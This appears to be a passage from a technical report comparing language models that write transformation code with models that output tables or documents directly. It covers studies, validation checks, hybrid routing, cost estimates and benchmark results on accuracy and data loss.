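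One study compared three methods using OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In the first, direct output, the model read every document and wrote out the values. In the second, it wrote one program per column based on a few sample documents, and this scored 13.8 F1 points lower than direct output. The third method combined many programs per column and scored 66.7, 10.1 points higher than direct output.

The combined method works like this:

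1. The model writes many candidate programs for a column. The system varies the prompt and the sample documents so that the candidates differ.
2. The model also reads up to ten documents itself and extracts the column's values. The system treats these answers as labels, although some of them may be wrong.
3. The system runs each candidate on the same documents and compares the results with the labels. It discards candidates that score 0.5 or less and keeps up to ten of the best.
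4. The remaining programs run on all documents. Each result counts as a vote for a value.
5. A statistical method called weak supervision estimates each program's accuracy from how the programs agree and disagree. It then gives the more accurate programs more weight in choosing the final value.

An empty result can mean that the document has no such value or that the program failed to find it. If the model found a value in most of the sample documents, the system treats an empty result as an abstention. Otherwise, the system counts it as a vote that the value is absent.

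The third step matters because voting only helps if the programs are accurate enough. Suppose three programs are each right 80% of the time, independently. The probability that at least two are right is then 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35%, which is worse than using one program. In Evaporate, about half of the candidate programs scored below 50 out of 100.

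A simple majority vote over the programs scored 56.2, about the same as direct output. Weak supervision alone reached 57.7, and discarding the poor candidates raised this to 64.8. Handling empty results added the last 1.9 points.

Programs from the same model also tend to share mistakes. If every candidate for the supplier file deletes the comma in "88,20", they all output 8820 and the vote selects it. The labels have a similar weakness because the same model supplied them. Arora and colleagues proved that the method can tolerate some wrong labels, but only if the labels' error rate stays below the margin of error accepted for the programs' estimated accuracies.

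The cost of direct output grows with the number of documents, while the cost of writing programs grows with the number of columns. For ten columns and documents of 10,000 tokens each, Arora and colleagues estimate that programs become cheaper at about 40 documents. For 10,000 documents, programs stay cheaper up to about 2,500 columns. In both cases, the programs for one column cost about as much as reading four documents. At 10,000 documents, the combined method used 110 times fewer tokens on average, and the average price fell from $5,157 to $39.

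Generated code's advantage in accuracy is less certain. Direct output did better on a collection of company emails, scoring 93.8 against 86.9 for generated code. The main test also required each method to choose the columns, and direct output often gave the same column different names in different documents. In a table transformation, the user usually specifies the columns, so this problem is less likely to arise.

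When Arora and colleagues supplied the column names, the two methods came out about even. In November 2026, Iyer, De Nobili and colleagues (2026), in *Trallie*, ran newer models on the same kinds of documents by direct output. The scores measure how much of the text in each extracted value matches the correct one:

| Documents | Evaporate, direct output | Evaporate, many programs | Trallie, direct output with Qwen3.8-27B |
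|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device reports | 78.0 | 80.1 | 97.2 |
| Film websites | 84.4 | 79.5 | 93.4 |
| University websites | 72.6 | 73.7 | 91.5 |

Trallie's lead may come from its newer model rather than its method. Text-davinci-003 is no longer available, and Iyer and colleagues did not have a current model write extraction programs. Even so, the results mean Evaporate's 2023 accuracy advantage is no longer a reason to prefer code for documents, though code still saves tokens on large collections.

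### Importing a price list of 2,000 rows

Dexter's *Processing Large Tables with Code, not Tool Calls* describes the loop in a commercial product that extracts data from contracts. One of its test documents is a German agreement of more than 50 pages with over 40 tables, one of which has about 2,000 price rows. When a model extracted the prices directly, it began to skip rows after a few hundred and then stopped early. Dexter considers a list missing only a handful of prices worse than an obviously incomplete one.

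The company now uses a program for such lists. Text recognition software first turns the document into text and stores each table separately. An agent then inspects the tables, writes a Ruby script and runs it in a sandbox. Tested helper functions handle recurring jobs, such as separating an amount from its currency, so the agent doesn't write that code each time.

Software then checks a sample of the resulting rows against the rules for a valid price item and returns any errors to the agent. Once the sample passes, the import runs in batches, and the agent returns to the script if an error occurs. Dexter reports that "almost all runs are one-shot" but gives no accuracy figures.

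A script can run without errors on the first attempt and still be wrong. Dexter's example script assumes that only the table on page 27 has a heading row. If a later table also had a heading, the script would try to import it as a product, and validation would probably reject it for lack of a price. If the table on page 27 had no heading, the script would skip its first product, and a check of only the imported rows would not detect the omission.

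### Five checks for the supplier file

Checks on the full output need no known answers, so they can cover all 240,000 rows. The first three take only a few lines:

```python
source = pd.read_csv("supplier_2025.csv", dtype=str, keep_default_na=False)
cells = source.drop(columns="product").stack()

assert len(long) == 12 * len(source)
assert not long.duplicated(["product", "month"]).any()
assert long["amount"].isna().sum() == (cells == "n/a").sum()
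```

Each `assert` stops the program if its condition is false. The first compares the row counts. The second requires every combination of product and month to be unique. The third requires the new table to have as many empty amounts as the source has "n/a" cells (21,467).

The fourth check compares totals. If the supplier states a total for each month, the program can compare it with the sum of the new column. Otherwise, someone has to calculate the total from the source text, and they should use different code because the same parsing rule would repeat any mistake. After a join, the comparison is simpler because the amounts are already numbers and their sum should not change.

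The fifth check traces each output value to its source cell. For this, the program saves the original text in a column called `original` before it converts the amounts. The next lines then show one conversion for each format:

```python
long["pattern"] = long["original"].str.replace(r"\d", "9", regex=True)
print(long.drop_duplicates("pattern")[["original", "amount"]])
```

With the first version of the supplier program, the result would include these rows:

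| original | amount |
|---|---|
| 1,204.50 | 1204.5 |
| € 310 | 310 |
| 88,20 | 8820 |
| 1.204,50 | 1.2045 |

A person can see at once that the last two are wrong. A second program can find amounts in the wrong month by looking up each product and month in the source file and comparing that cell with `original`.

Each check detects some of the bugs described earlier and misses others:

| Check | Detects | Misses |
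|---|---|---|
| Row count | Rows that a join drops | A join that drops 1,800 rows and duplicates 1,800 others; all wrong amounts |
| Unique keys | Products that a join duplicates | Missing products; all wrong amounts |
| Count of empty amounts | Amounts the program couldn't convert and left blank; "n/a" replaced by zero | "88,20" read as 8820 |
| Monthly totals | Large misreadings; missing or duplicate products; amounts in the wrong month | "n/a" replaced by zero; errors that cancel out |
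| Tracing to the source | Wrong conversions; amounts in the wrong month; fabricated values | Source rows that never reached the output; the wrong source file |

Tracing from the output back to the source can't find source data that the output is missing. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that move databases to a new format. If the agent leaves a column out of the new design, a check based on that design can't detect the loss, so the paper adds a check that starts from the source tables. Some of the warnings from this check concern intended changes, such as a renamed value, and someone has to sort these from real losses.

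None of the five checks can tell whether the user wanted net or gross amounts.

### How many errors such checks find

*Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these checks when loading scientific tables into a database. Models propose the database layout, and ordinary software tests the proposal and moves the data. Every source row must end up either in the database or in quarantine, a separate store for rows with a stated problem. If the row counts don't add up, the system undoes that part of the load.

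One of their datasets shows why unique keys matter. It came from seven groups of patients, and the patient numbers restarted at 1 in each group. A loader that kept one row per number would finish without an error but store 30 patients instead of 151 and link most samples to the wrong person. A model proposed this layout in one run, and the checks rejected it. The supplier data would have the same problem if seven suppliers all had a product called P00001.

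Across four datasets, 9 of the 20 first proposals failed a check. The system repaired eight of them, and a one-line instruction from a reviewer fixed the ninth. All 45.1 million values were accounted for, including 18 that the system quarantined because their cells contained an Excel error message.

Rankothge and colleagues then planted nine errors in copies of the data, such as a duplicated row, a missing patient code and the word "high" in a column of numbers. The system quarantined or recorded all nine. But none was a plausible wrong number, such as 8820 in place of 88.20, which a count of rows and values wouldn't reveal. Several of the errors tested weaknesses the researchers had already found and fixed.

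Yan and colleagues measured how checks affect whole analyses. Their system, RADAR, tests an agent's operations while the agent works. For example, it rejects a join without a matching condition, and a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". It rejects such a search only if it has a complete list of the column's values, because a sample might have missed some.

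With RADAR, 28.1% of the delivered results were silently wrong, about a third less than with DS-STAR, the agent used for the error count. Wrong transformations fell by 70%, but errors from using the wrong data, or the wrong part of the right data, fell by only 11%. This fits the limits of the five checks, which compare the output with the chosen source and can't detect a wrong choice of source. RADAR also explores files differently from DS-STAR, so the checks don't account for the entire improvement. Without the checks, RADAR's silent errors rose from 289 to 377.

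A program that passes every check can still give a wrong answer. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about company data and checks each query before and after it runs. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, but they also missed errors. In one set of questions, 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong, and in another, 8 of 24 were wrong.

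A model can write the tests too, but someone has to review them. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote 25 tests for three tables. All ran, but only nine were useful. Four repeated other tests, and twelve did not help detect any further errors.

### When the next file arrives

If the supplier sends a 2026 file in the same layout, a tested program can process it without a model, at almost no cost. Wang and colleagues designed TabClean for this kind of reuse, but they tested its programs on the remaining rows of the same table, not on files from later years. They expect a program to miss new kinds of errors but its guards to limit damage to other values.

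If the supplier renames `product` to `item`, `melt` can't find the column and the program stops with an error. But some changes raise no error. If the new file has an extra column called `total`, `melt` treats it as a thirteenth month, and every product's yearly sum doubles.

To catch such changes, the program can compare each new file with what it expects before it transforms anything:

```python
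expected = {"product"} | {f"{year}-{m:02d}" for m in range(1, 13)}
assert set(wide.columns) == expected
assert set(patterns) <= known_patterns
```

Here `patterns` holds the number formats in the new file, and `known_patterns` holds those that a person has approved. The first condition finds missing, renamed and extra columns. The second stops the program when a new format appears. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) describes a system that makes a similar check between the steps of a job and stops if a column is missing, unexpected or of the wrong type.

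A change in what the values mean can go undetected by both conditions. If the supplier starts reporting amounts in thousands of euros, the columns and formats may stay the same. Comparing each month's total with the previous year's would reveal the resulting drop by a factor of 1,000, but not a switch from net to gross amounts, which could look like ordinary growth.

Files can also arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) had eleven models write programs that update a database whenever new data arrive. On one fixed set of data, 86% to 100% of each model's programs gave the right result. When Kothari delivered the same records in different ways, 7.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 79.2% (Codestral) of each model's passing programs produced a wrong table without an error message.

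In one case, a program checked whether a sale was already in the database but not whether it appeared twice in the new delivery, so revenue came out 59% too high. The supplier program avoids this problem because it replaces its output file on every run. A version that added its rows to a database would double the amounts if someone ran it twice on the same file.

A warning in the prompt that data might arrive late or more than once removed all observed silent failures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. A crash is easier to deal with than an unnoticed wrong total. Kothari recommends running a program twice on the same data before trusting it.

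When a check stops the program, a model can help repair it. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a renamed column. An agent compares the columns with those of the last successful run, identifies the new name and proposes a change to the code. A person has to approve the change before it takes effect. For the supplier program, that person could also rerun the 2025 development set to check that the repair for the new file hasn't broken the old rules.

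## Transformations that depend on meaning, and systems that mix code with model calls

Every change to the supplier file so far has followed a rule that fits into a few lines of code. Suppose the supplier also sends a short description of each product, such as "A4 paper, 500 sheets", and the company wants to sort the products into the 40 categories of its own catalogue. No formula can do this, because a person or a model has to recognise what each product is.

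### Rules, lookup tables and judgements

Code suits a transformation if a short rule covers many values. One multiplication converts any number of weights from pounds to kilograms. To decide whether "cordless mouse M185" and "Logitech wireless mouse, grey" are the same product, however, someone has to know that Logitech sells a mouse with that number, and this knowledge is no help with the next pair. Many tasks lie between these two:

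| Transformation | What a program needs |
|---|---|
| "€ 310" to 310 | A text rule |
| Pounds to kilograms | A formula |
| Gregorian to Hijri dates | A longer algorithm |
| Country names to two-letter codes | A list of about 250 entries |
| Companies to their chief executives | A list that keeps changing |
| Product descriptions to categories | A judgement about each description |
| Two descriptions to "same" or "different" | A judgement about each pair |

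Country codes are a borderline case. A program can contain the whole list of codes and use it to convert any number of rows. But if the model writes the list itself, it could give Niger the code NG, which belongs to Nigeria, and the program would copy that fabricated value into every row for Niger. Using a published list avoids this problem. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026) took its country codes from an existing Python library.

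Other mappings have no ready-made list. Steiner and Bizer combined data on games, companies and music from several sources, each with its own labels for genres or industries. They had GPT-5.2 write mappings from the source labels to the target labels, which software then applied to the tables. These mappings converted 114,420 values in 7 columns, while ordinary code converted 236,610 values in 17 columns. The model calls for this step cost $0.66. About 8% of the labelled values stayed unchanged, because the mapping keeps the original when no target label fits. Steiner and Bizer inspected the mappings and found them sensible, but don't give an error rate.

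Transforming even a column of numbers can require knowing what the numbers describe. One album in their data had a duration of "2000", which the code interpreted as minutes. A person would suspect seconds, because 2000 minutes is about 33 hours, far longer than an ordinary album.

### Li and Döhmen's comparison with GPT-4

*Towards Efficient Data Wrangling with LLMs using Code Generation* (Li and Döhmen, 2024) compared code with per-row model calls on both kinds of task. GPT-4 received a description of each task and a few solved examples, wrote a Python function, and revised the function if it crashed or scored too low on the examples. The system repeated this several times and ranked the functions by score.

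For transformations of single values, GPT-4 saw three examples. The table gives F1 scores and includes an older programming-by-example system:

| Set of tasks | Per-row model calls | Code from GPT-4 | Programming by example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing searches, meaning | 54.0 | 91.6 | 32.0 |
| Bing searches, units | – | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Stack Overflow | 65.3 | 87.4 | 63.0 |
| FF-GR-Trifacta | – | 83.7 | 91.0 |
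| Head cases | – | 74.6 | 82.0 |

Code scored 37.6 points higher than per-row calls on the Bing tasks that involve meaning. A task can require knowledge and still suit code if the model can put all of that knowledge into one function. Converting Roman numerals is an example, because a few rules cover every numeral.

The results were very different when the answer depended on individual records. Here GPT-4 saw ten examples. The scores are F1, except for missing values, where they are accuracy:

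| Task | Data | Per-row model calls | Code from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | Fodors-Zagats (restaurants) | 100 | 95.5 |
| | Beer | 100 | 75.0 |
| | DBLP-ACM (research papers) | 96.6 | 19.7 |
| | DBLP-Google Scholar (research papers) | 83.8 | 69.7 |
| | Amazon-Google (software) | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| | iTunes-Amazon (music) | 98.2 | 70.0 |
| | Walmart-Amazon (electronics) | 87.0 | 25.5 |
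| Filling in missing values | Buy | 98.5 | 84.6 |
| | Restaurant | 88.4 | 50 |
| Detecting errors | Hospital | 97.8 | 23.5 |
| | Adult | 99.1 | 100 (income column only) |

Li and Döhmen attribute the losses to tasks that require an understanding of meaning. This doesn't fully explain code's score of 19.7 on DBLP-ACM. Per-row calls scored higher on that dataset than on DBLP-Google Scholar, but code scored 50 points lower. GPT-4 may have written a poor matching function.

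On Hospital, the function treated any word that wasn't in its examples as a typo, so it worked perfectly on some columns and scored 0.9% on others. A larger development set can help. With 150 corrected rows, TabClean later did much better on the hospital table, even though it had to repair the errors as well as find them.

Li and Döhmen took the per-row scores from earlier work, so the columns may differ in model as well as method. Their large gains on value transformation also haven't appeared in every test. In the MegaTran tests with GPT-4o, a plain request for code did worse than direct output on tasks from both Bing and Stack Overflow.

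### Later results on matching and missing values

*Data Wrangling Task Automation Using Code-Generating Language Models* (Akella and Narayanam, 2025) compared generated code with per-row model calls on a table of airline data and a table of supermarket products. In six tests of filling in missing values and finding or correcting errors, code was as accurate as per-row calls or up to 4 percentage points better. Generating the code took 15 to 34 model calls per test, while the per-row method took about 1,400 or 1,500.

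The system looks for columns that determine each other. For example, in a table of coffee shops, a shop is open 24 hours if its opening and closing times are both midnight. When a task needs outside knowledge, the system can give the model a sample from a reference table. The results therefore show what code can do when the answer is already in the data or in a supplied list.

A simple rule can do as well as a language model at record matching if the pairs are easy. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared the two on 2,194 pairs of product names from two shops, half of them matches. The rule divided the number of words two names shared by the number of distinct words in both, and declared a match if the result was at least 0.2. Its F1 score was 0.950, and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.948. Shrestha drew the non-matching pairs at random, so most of them probably had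 little in common.

The model did better at finding products with the wrong manufacturer, scoring 0.833. A rule that looked for the manufacturer's name in the product title scored 0.721. The rule wrongly flagged "SYMC Backup Exec", for instance, because SYMC is the stock ticker of its maker, Symantec. The model could make such connections, but it also accepted wrong manufacturers that it did not recognize.

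Harder pairs remain difficult for newer models. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) tested GPT-5.1-mini on four of the sets that Li and Döhmen used. With two solved examples in the prompt, it reached F1 scores of 0.978 on DBLP-ACM, 0.899 on DBLP-Google Scholar, 0.816 on Walmart-Amazon and 0.678 on Amazon-Google. These are close to the older per-row scores. GPT-5.1-mini is a small model, so the strongest current models may do better.

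Prompts for per-row calls need testing as much as programs do. Shrestha told GPT-4o-mini to give more weight to shared model numbers. In a trial on 117 pairs, this fixed 28 errors and introduced one new error. But on all 2,194 pairs, it lowered the F1 from 0.948 to 0.914 because the model rejected many true matches.

### Routing tasks and rows

A hybrid system uses code for some rows or steps and model calls for others. Li and Döhmen proposed one with two routers, but they did not build the routers or test them:

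1. The user describes the task and can add examples.
2. A task router, which could be a small language model, sorts the task into a known type and so determines whether code can solve it. If not, a model processes every row.
3. If code can solve it, a model writes and tests a function.
4. The model also writes a row router, a piece of code that accepts only the inputs the function can handle. For Roman numerals, it could require that a value contain no characters except I, V, X, L, C, D and M.
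5. The function processes the accepted rows. For the others, the model writes further functions until only a few rows remain.
6. A model or a person handles those rows one at a time.

A row router resembles a guard, except that it sends a rejected value to another method instead of leaving it unchanged. Rejecting a value the function could have handled causes an unnecessary model call, but accepting one it can't handle causes a silent error, so a strict router is usually better than a lenient one. For example, the router for Roman numerals would accept the word "CIVIC", which a common conversion function would turn into 203.

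### TabulaX and its four classes

Dargahi Nobari and Rafiei (2025), in *TabulaX*, built a system that routes whole columns. The user supplies a few pairs of source and target values, and GPT-4o assigns the column to one of four classes. Each class has its own method:

- For text changes, such as turning names into usernames, the model writes a Python function.
- For numbers, ordinary software fits several kinds of formula to the examples and keeps the one with the smallest error.
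- For algorithmic conversions, such as Gregorian to Hijri dates, the model first names the conversion and then writes a function.
- For general transformations, such as companies to chief executives, the model names the two types of value and then supplies the target for each row. A table of n rows can need n + 1 calls.

The researchers wanted to join tables, so their main measure counts a result as right if the correct target is the closest one in the other table. Exact matching matters more when the result goes into a new table:

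| Class | Tables | F1, closest match | F1, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 207 | 0.955 | 0.802 |
| Numbers | 60 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Algorithmic | 105 | 0.865 | 0.604 |
| General | 76 | 0.567 | 0.507 |

General transformations had the lowest scores. When the model was asked to name the banks behind SWIFT codes, which identify banks in international payments, its answers fit the task, but the names were often made up. Some of its other answers were marked wrong only because there were several valid answers, such as different actors from the same film.

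GPT-4o classified about 85% of the tables correctly. On one set of web tables, using its classifications gave an exact-match F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.770 using the researchers' own. It had labelled some difficult text changes as general, so the model wrote those values directly instead of searching for a function that covered every row. Direct output can therefore work better for irregular text, even when the task seems suited to code.

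### Programs that call a model on selected values

A program can also contain the model calls itself. Binder, a system from 2022, was an early example that allowed such calls inside SQL and Python. For the product categories, the program could look like this:

```python
words = {"paper": "Stationery", "cable": "Electronics", "mug": "Kitchen"}

def by_rule(text):
    found = {words[w] for w in text.lower().split() if w in words}
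    return found.pop() if len(found) == 1 else None

items["category"] = items["description"].map(by_rule)
rest = items["category"].isna()
answers = {t: ask_model(t, categories)
           for t in items.loc[rest, "description"].unique()}
assert set(answers.values()) <= set(categories)
items.loc[rest, "category"] = items.loc[rest, "description"].map(answers)
items["method"] = rest.map({True: "model", False: "rule"})
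```

The function `by_rule` assigns a category if the words in a description point to exactly one. The program then calls the model, through the function `ask_model`, once for each distinct remaining description. The `assert` line stops the program if the model returns a category that isn't in the catalogue. The last line records which method filled each value.

*Play by the Type Rules* (2025) describes a similar sequence of steps for SQL. The database runs ordinary joins and filters first, so the model has fewer values to process. The model handles each distinct value once, and its answers go into a temporary table that the final query can use.

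The order can greatly affect the cost. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (Nie, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the eight youngest Japanese Formula One drivers in a table without nationalities or birth dates. One plan asks a model for every driver's nationality and then for the birth dates of the Japanese drivers. Another narrows the candidates with SQL and sends the remaining ones to the model together. Both plans gave the right answer, but the second cost a twentieth as much.

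### Database operators backed by a model

Some database systems, such as the research systems LOTUS and Palimpzest, offer model calls as ready-made operations called semantic operators. The user describes a condition or a change in words, and a model applies it to the data. DocETL offers similar operators for collections of documents, and *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) describes an optimiser for DocETL that can replace a model-backed operator with code.

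A filter in its simplest form needs one model call per row. Matching two tables needs one call for every pair of rows, and the number of comparisons needed for sorting grows with the square of the table's length, as *Sema* (2026) explains. Matching 20,000 supplier products against an equally long catalogue would take 400 million calls. At about 150 tokens per pair and $1 per million tokens, that would cost $60,000.

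Systems reduce this number in several ways. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) puts many rows from both tables into each call, which cuts the number of calls by a factor of 5 to 300. Another method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and sends only similar pairs to the model. Keeping the 20 most similar catalogue entries for each supplier product leaves 400,000 pairs and lowers the price to about $60.

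This saving can reduce accuracy, because a true match may not be among the similar pairs. *SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one task that required matching film reviews, LOTUS used embeddings to preselect pairs and reached an F1 of 0.21 for $1.81, while Palimpzest reached 0.68 for $7.72.

Steiner and Bizer used the model only to label training examples. Their system repeatedly trained small classifiers on text similarities, found the pairs on which the classifiers disagreed most, and had GPT-5.2 label those. The finished classifiers then matched the remaining pairs without a language model. Their average F1 was 0.937, compared with 0.916 for classifiers trained on human labels. The labels cost $4.95, while labelling every candidate pair would have cost about $466. All of the data was public, so some of it may have been in GPT-5.2's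 training data.

Nie and colleagues compared several designs on 80 questions about databases from which the benchmark's makers had removed columns. A system had to supply the missing facts from a model's knowledge, and an answer counted only if the entire result was right. The planning model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in values:

| System | Correct answers | Cost of model calls on the data |
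|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 19.2% | – |
| Palimpzest | 12.5% | $47.56 |
| LOTUS | 20.8% | $2.60 |
| BlendSQL, with model calls inside SQL | 30.0% | $273.95 |
| Agent that chooses SQL or model calls at each step | 32.1% | $3.11 |
| The same agent with advice learned from 40 other questions | 35.4% | $0.86 |

LOTUS and Palimpzest ran programs fixed in advance, whereas the agents could look at intermediate results before deciding what to do next. Much of the learned advice favoured code over model calls. Even the best system got almost two thirds of the questions wrong, so mixing code and model calls doesn't make systems reliable at supplying missing knowledge.

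### Turning a judgement into code

Dong and Wang (2026), in *From Interpretation to Compilation*, tried to remove all per-row model calls. They had gpt-5-mini translate each semantic operator into a Python function once, then ran the function on every row. For example, their function for finding beginner-friendly machine learning courses requires the difficulty to be "beginner" and looks for terms such as "Deep Learning", "ML" and "AI" in the title and subject.

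Such a function only approximates the judgement. It would accept a beginner's course called "HTML Basics", because "HTML" contains "ML", and it would miss "Introduction to Neural Networks" if the subject didn't include one of the listed terms.

Across 100 different value transformations, the functions gave the same result as per-row calls for 91% of the values, though the per-row answers may themselves be wrong. On ten film queries from SemBench, the functions reduced the number of model calls from 601 to 10. On the six queries with usable scores, the functions averaged 98% accuracy and per-row calls averaged 81%. This was a small test, since no query needed more than 272 seconds or 150 calls with the original method. Dong and Wang found that code works less well for open-ended judgements and suggest keeping model calls for the hard cases.

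### The cost when code handles 97% of the rows

Suppose the keyword rules assign a category to 19,400 of the 20,000 products, or 97%, and leave 600 different descriptions for the model. Each call contains 400 tokens of instructions and categories and 30 tokens of description, and the answer takes 10 tokens. Nie and colleagues give the price of Claude Haiku 4.5 as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. One call then costs:

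430 × $0.000001 + 10 × $0.000005 = $0.00048

A stronger model writes the program. If it reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000, this costs another 8 cents at the prices of Claude Fable 5.2. The table also shows the cost of sending 50 descriptions per call, so that the model reads the instructions less often:

| | One product per call | 50 products per call |
|---|---|---|
| Model for all 20,000 products | $9.60 | $1.76 |
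| Code for 97%, model for 600 | $0.37 | $0.13 |

For a table of this size, the rules save too little money to be much of a reason to write them. With 20 million products and the same proportions, running the model on the whole table would cost $9,600, while running it only on the 3% that code can't handle would cost $288. However large the table is, the rules can't reduce the cost by more than a factor of 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33. Raising the share that code handles from 97% to 99% would cut the remaining model cost by two thirds.

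The more useful saving may be in the time a person spends checking. At ten seconds per product, reviewing the model's 600 answers takes 100 minutes, while reviewing all 20,000 would take about 56 hours.

This only helps if the rules are right about the products they accept. The program above, for example, would file "Paper tray for laser printer" under stationery. If the rules misplace 1% of the products they accept, that makes 194 errors, and no model call or review of the other 600 products will find them. If the model gets 5% of its 600 products wrong, that adds only 30 errors.

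### What changes once a model fills in a value

When a model call fills in a value, the model can fabricate it, just as it can when it writes the whole table directly. The other columns keep the program's guarantees, provided the model doesn't rewrite them. *From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (2026) describes a system in which the model returns only the new value or, for a filter, the row numbers to keep. Software applies the answer to the original table, so the model can't miscopy existing values.

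A filter or a join needs more caution than a new column. If the model puts a stationery product in the wrong category, the row is still there and someone can correct it. But if a later step keeps only stationery, it removes that row, and every total calculated from the result is wrong.

The result may also change from one run to the next. Shrestha asked GPT-4o-mini about the same 200 pairs five times, with a setting that allows some randomness, and it gave the same answer every time for 99% of them. Saving and reusing the answers makes the next run repeatable. Asking once per distinct description ensures that identical descriptions get the same category, but neither step corrects wrong answers.

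Checks on the form of the output still work. A program can count the rows and reject categories that aren't in the catalogue, but it can't confirm that a mug belongs under "Kitchen". Tracing a category to its source only shows the description it was based on, and a person has to judge whether the category fits.

Nie and colleagues examined 52 questions that their best system got wrong in one run. Wrong values from model calls caused 17 of the failures, and wrong values from SQL or generated rules caused 15. Another 16 results contained the wrong rows, and the last 4 failures were technical. Checking only the values that came from a model would therefore have missed many of the errors.

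## What accuracy comparisons of code and direct output show

To measure how much code itself improves accuracy, researchers need to have one model transform the same table twice, once by outputting the data directly and once by writing a program, and score both results the same way. Most comparisons also change something else. Li and Döhmen took their per-row scores from earlier work, TabClean had many more corrected rows than the system that used per-row model calls, and Evaporate's main test let each method name its own columns.

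### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Four things should stay the same:

- Both methods should use the same model with the same settings, because a newer model can change the scores more than a switch of method does.
- Both should have the same instructions, solved examples and documentation. A program may open the file while direct output needs the table as text, since that is part of the difference between the methods.
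- Both should have the same budget. If a program gets three attempts and a chance to correct errors, direct output should too. Equal attempts don't mean equal spending, however. For the supplier file, one direct output at $56 costs as much as almost 1,900 programs at 3 cents.
- Researchers should score both results with the same measure, and it should fit the purpose of the table.

Which method does better can depend on how accuracy is measured. In the earlier example, direct output made 24 scattered errors in the supplier table, while a program misread a tenth of the amounts. Direct output therefore gets 99.99% of the amounts right and the program only 90%. Both score zero if only a perfect table counts, and the program does better if the measure is how many corrections someone has to make.

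In many comparisons, models answer questions about a table instead of producing a new one. These results apply only partly to table transformation, because an answer is usually a few words long. A model that answers directly has little to copy and can't lose its place in a long output.

The tables are often short as well. *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 25 kinds of table task, includes questions from TabFact, in which a model decides whether a statement about a table is true. Three quarters of these questions had at most 836 tokens, enough for about 37 rows of the supplier file.

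An answer to a question can also be right when some cells are wrong, as the tests by Yang, Zhu and colleagues showed, and a total with a few wrong amounts may still be close enough to count as correct. Some questions are vague or depend on untidy cells that a person would understand at a glance, and code handles these less well than it handles a transformation with a clear rule. All of this favours direct answers, so results on questions probably understate how much code helps with a large, regular table like the supplier's.

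### Twenty edits in a row

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from April 2026, requires models to output whole documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) assembled 310 sets of working files from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and sheet music. They used only reversible edits so that they could score the results without preparing a correct version of each one. For example, the model must split a non-profit organisation's ledger into one file per expense category. In a new session, it must merge these files back into one ledger in date order.

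If s is the original document, σ the edit and σ⁻¹ its reversal, one round trip produces

ŝ = σ⁻¹(σ(s))

and the score is sim(s, ŝ), which is 1 for a perfect model. To calculate it, software breaks both documents into their parts and compares those. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

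Each round trip started from the result of the last one, so errors could accumulate over ten round trips, or 20 edits. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it didn't need.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5, an average loss of about 25%, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Results depended heavily on the kind of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models completed all 20 edits with almost no loss, but Gemini did so in only 11 of the 52 fields.

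For every model, at least 80% of the damage came from round trips that lost 10 points or more. Weaker models mostly deleted content, and the strongest ones mostly altered it. In an analysis of GPT-5.2, edits that rearranged a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more damage than changes to individual strings. This matches the JSON experiment by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in which models kept most values but put many of them in the wrong group.

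For someone who transforms a table once, the most relevant score is the one after the first round trip, which was 94.3 for GPT-5.4. If the model had lost the same share on each of the ten round trips, it would have ended at about 56% (0.943¹⁰), but it ended higher because its losses slowed down. Longer documents lost much more over many edits. With 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 after one round trip and 91.4 after ten. With 10,000 tokens, or about 440 rows of the supplier file, it scored 90.1 after one and 59.9 after ten.

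Round-trip scores can also miss errors in the intermediate files. If the model puts a travel expense in the office supplies file, merging the files still returns the entry to the ledger, so the score stays the same.

### The same edits with tools

In the main test, the models had to write out every changed file themselves. Laban and colleagues then gave four of them tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse:

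| Model | One round trip, no tools | One round trip, tools | Ten round trips, no tools | Ten round trips, tools | Edits made only by running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% |

After ten round trips, tools had cost the models 6 points on average and GPT-5.4 about 3. The researchers give several reasons:

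- Their harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, was a basic one that they had not optimised.
- With tools, the models read 2 to 4.6 times as many tokens, and models tend to do worse with longer contexts.
- The models often wrote the new file by hand even though they could have run code.
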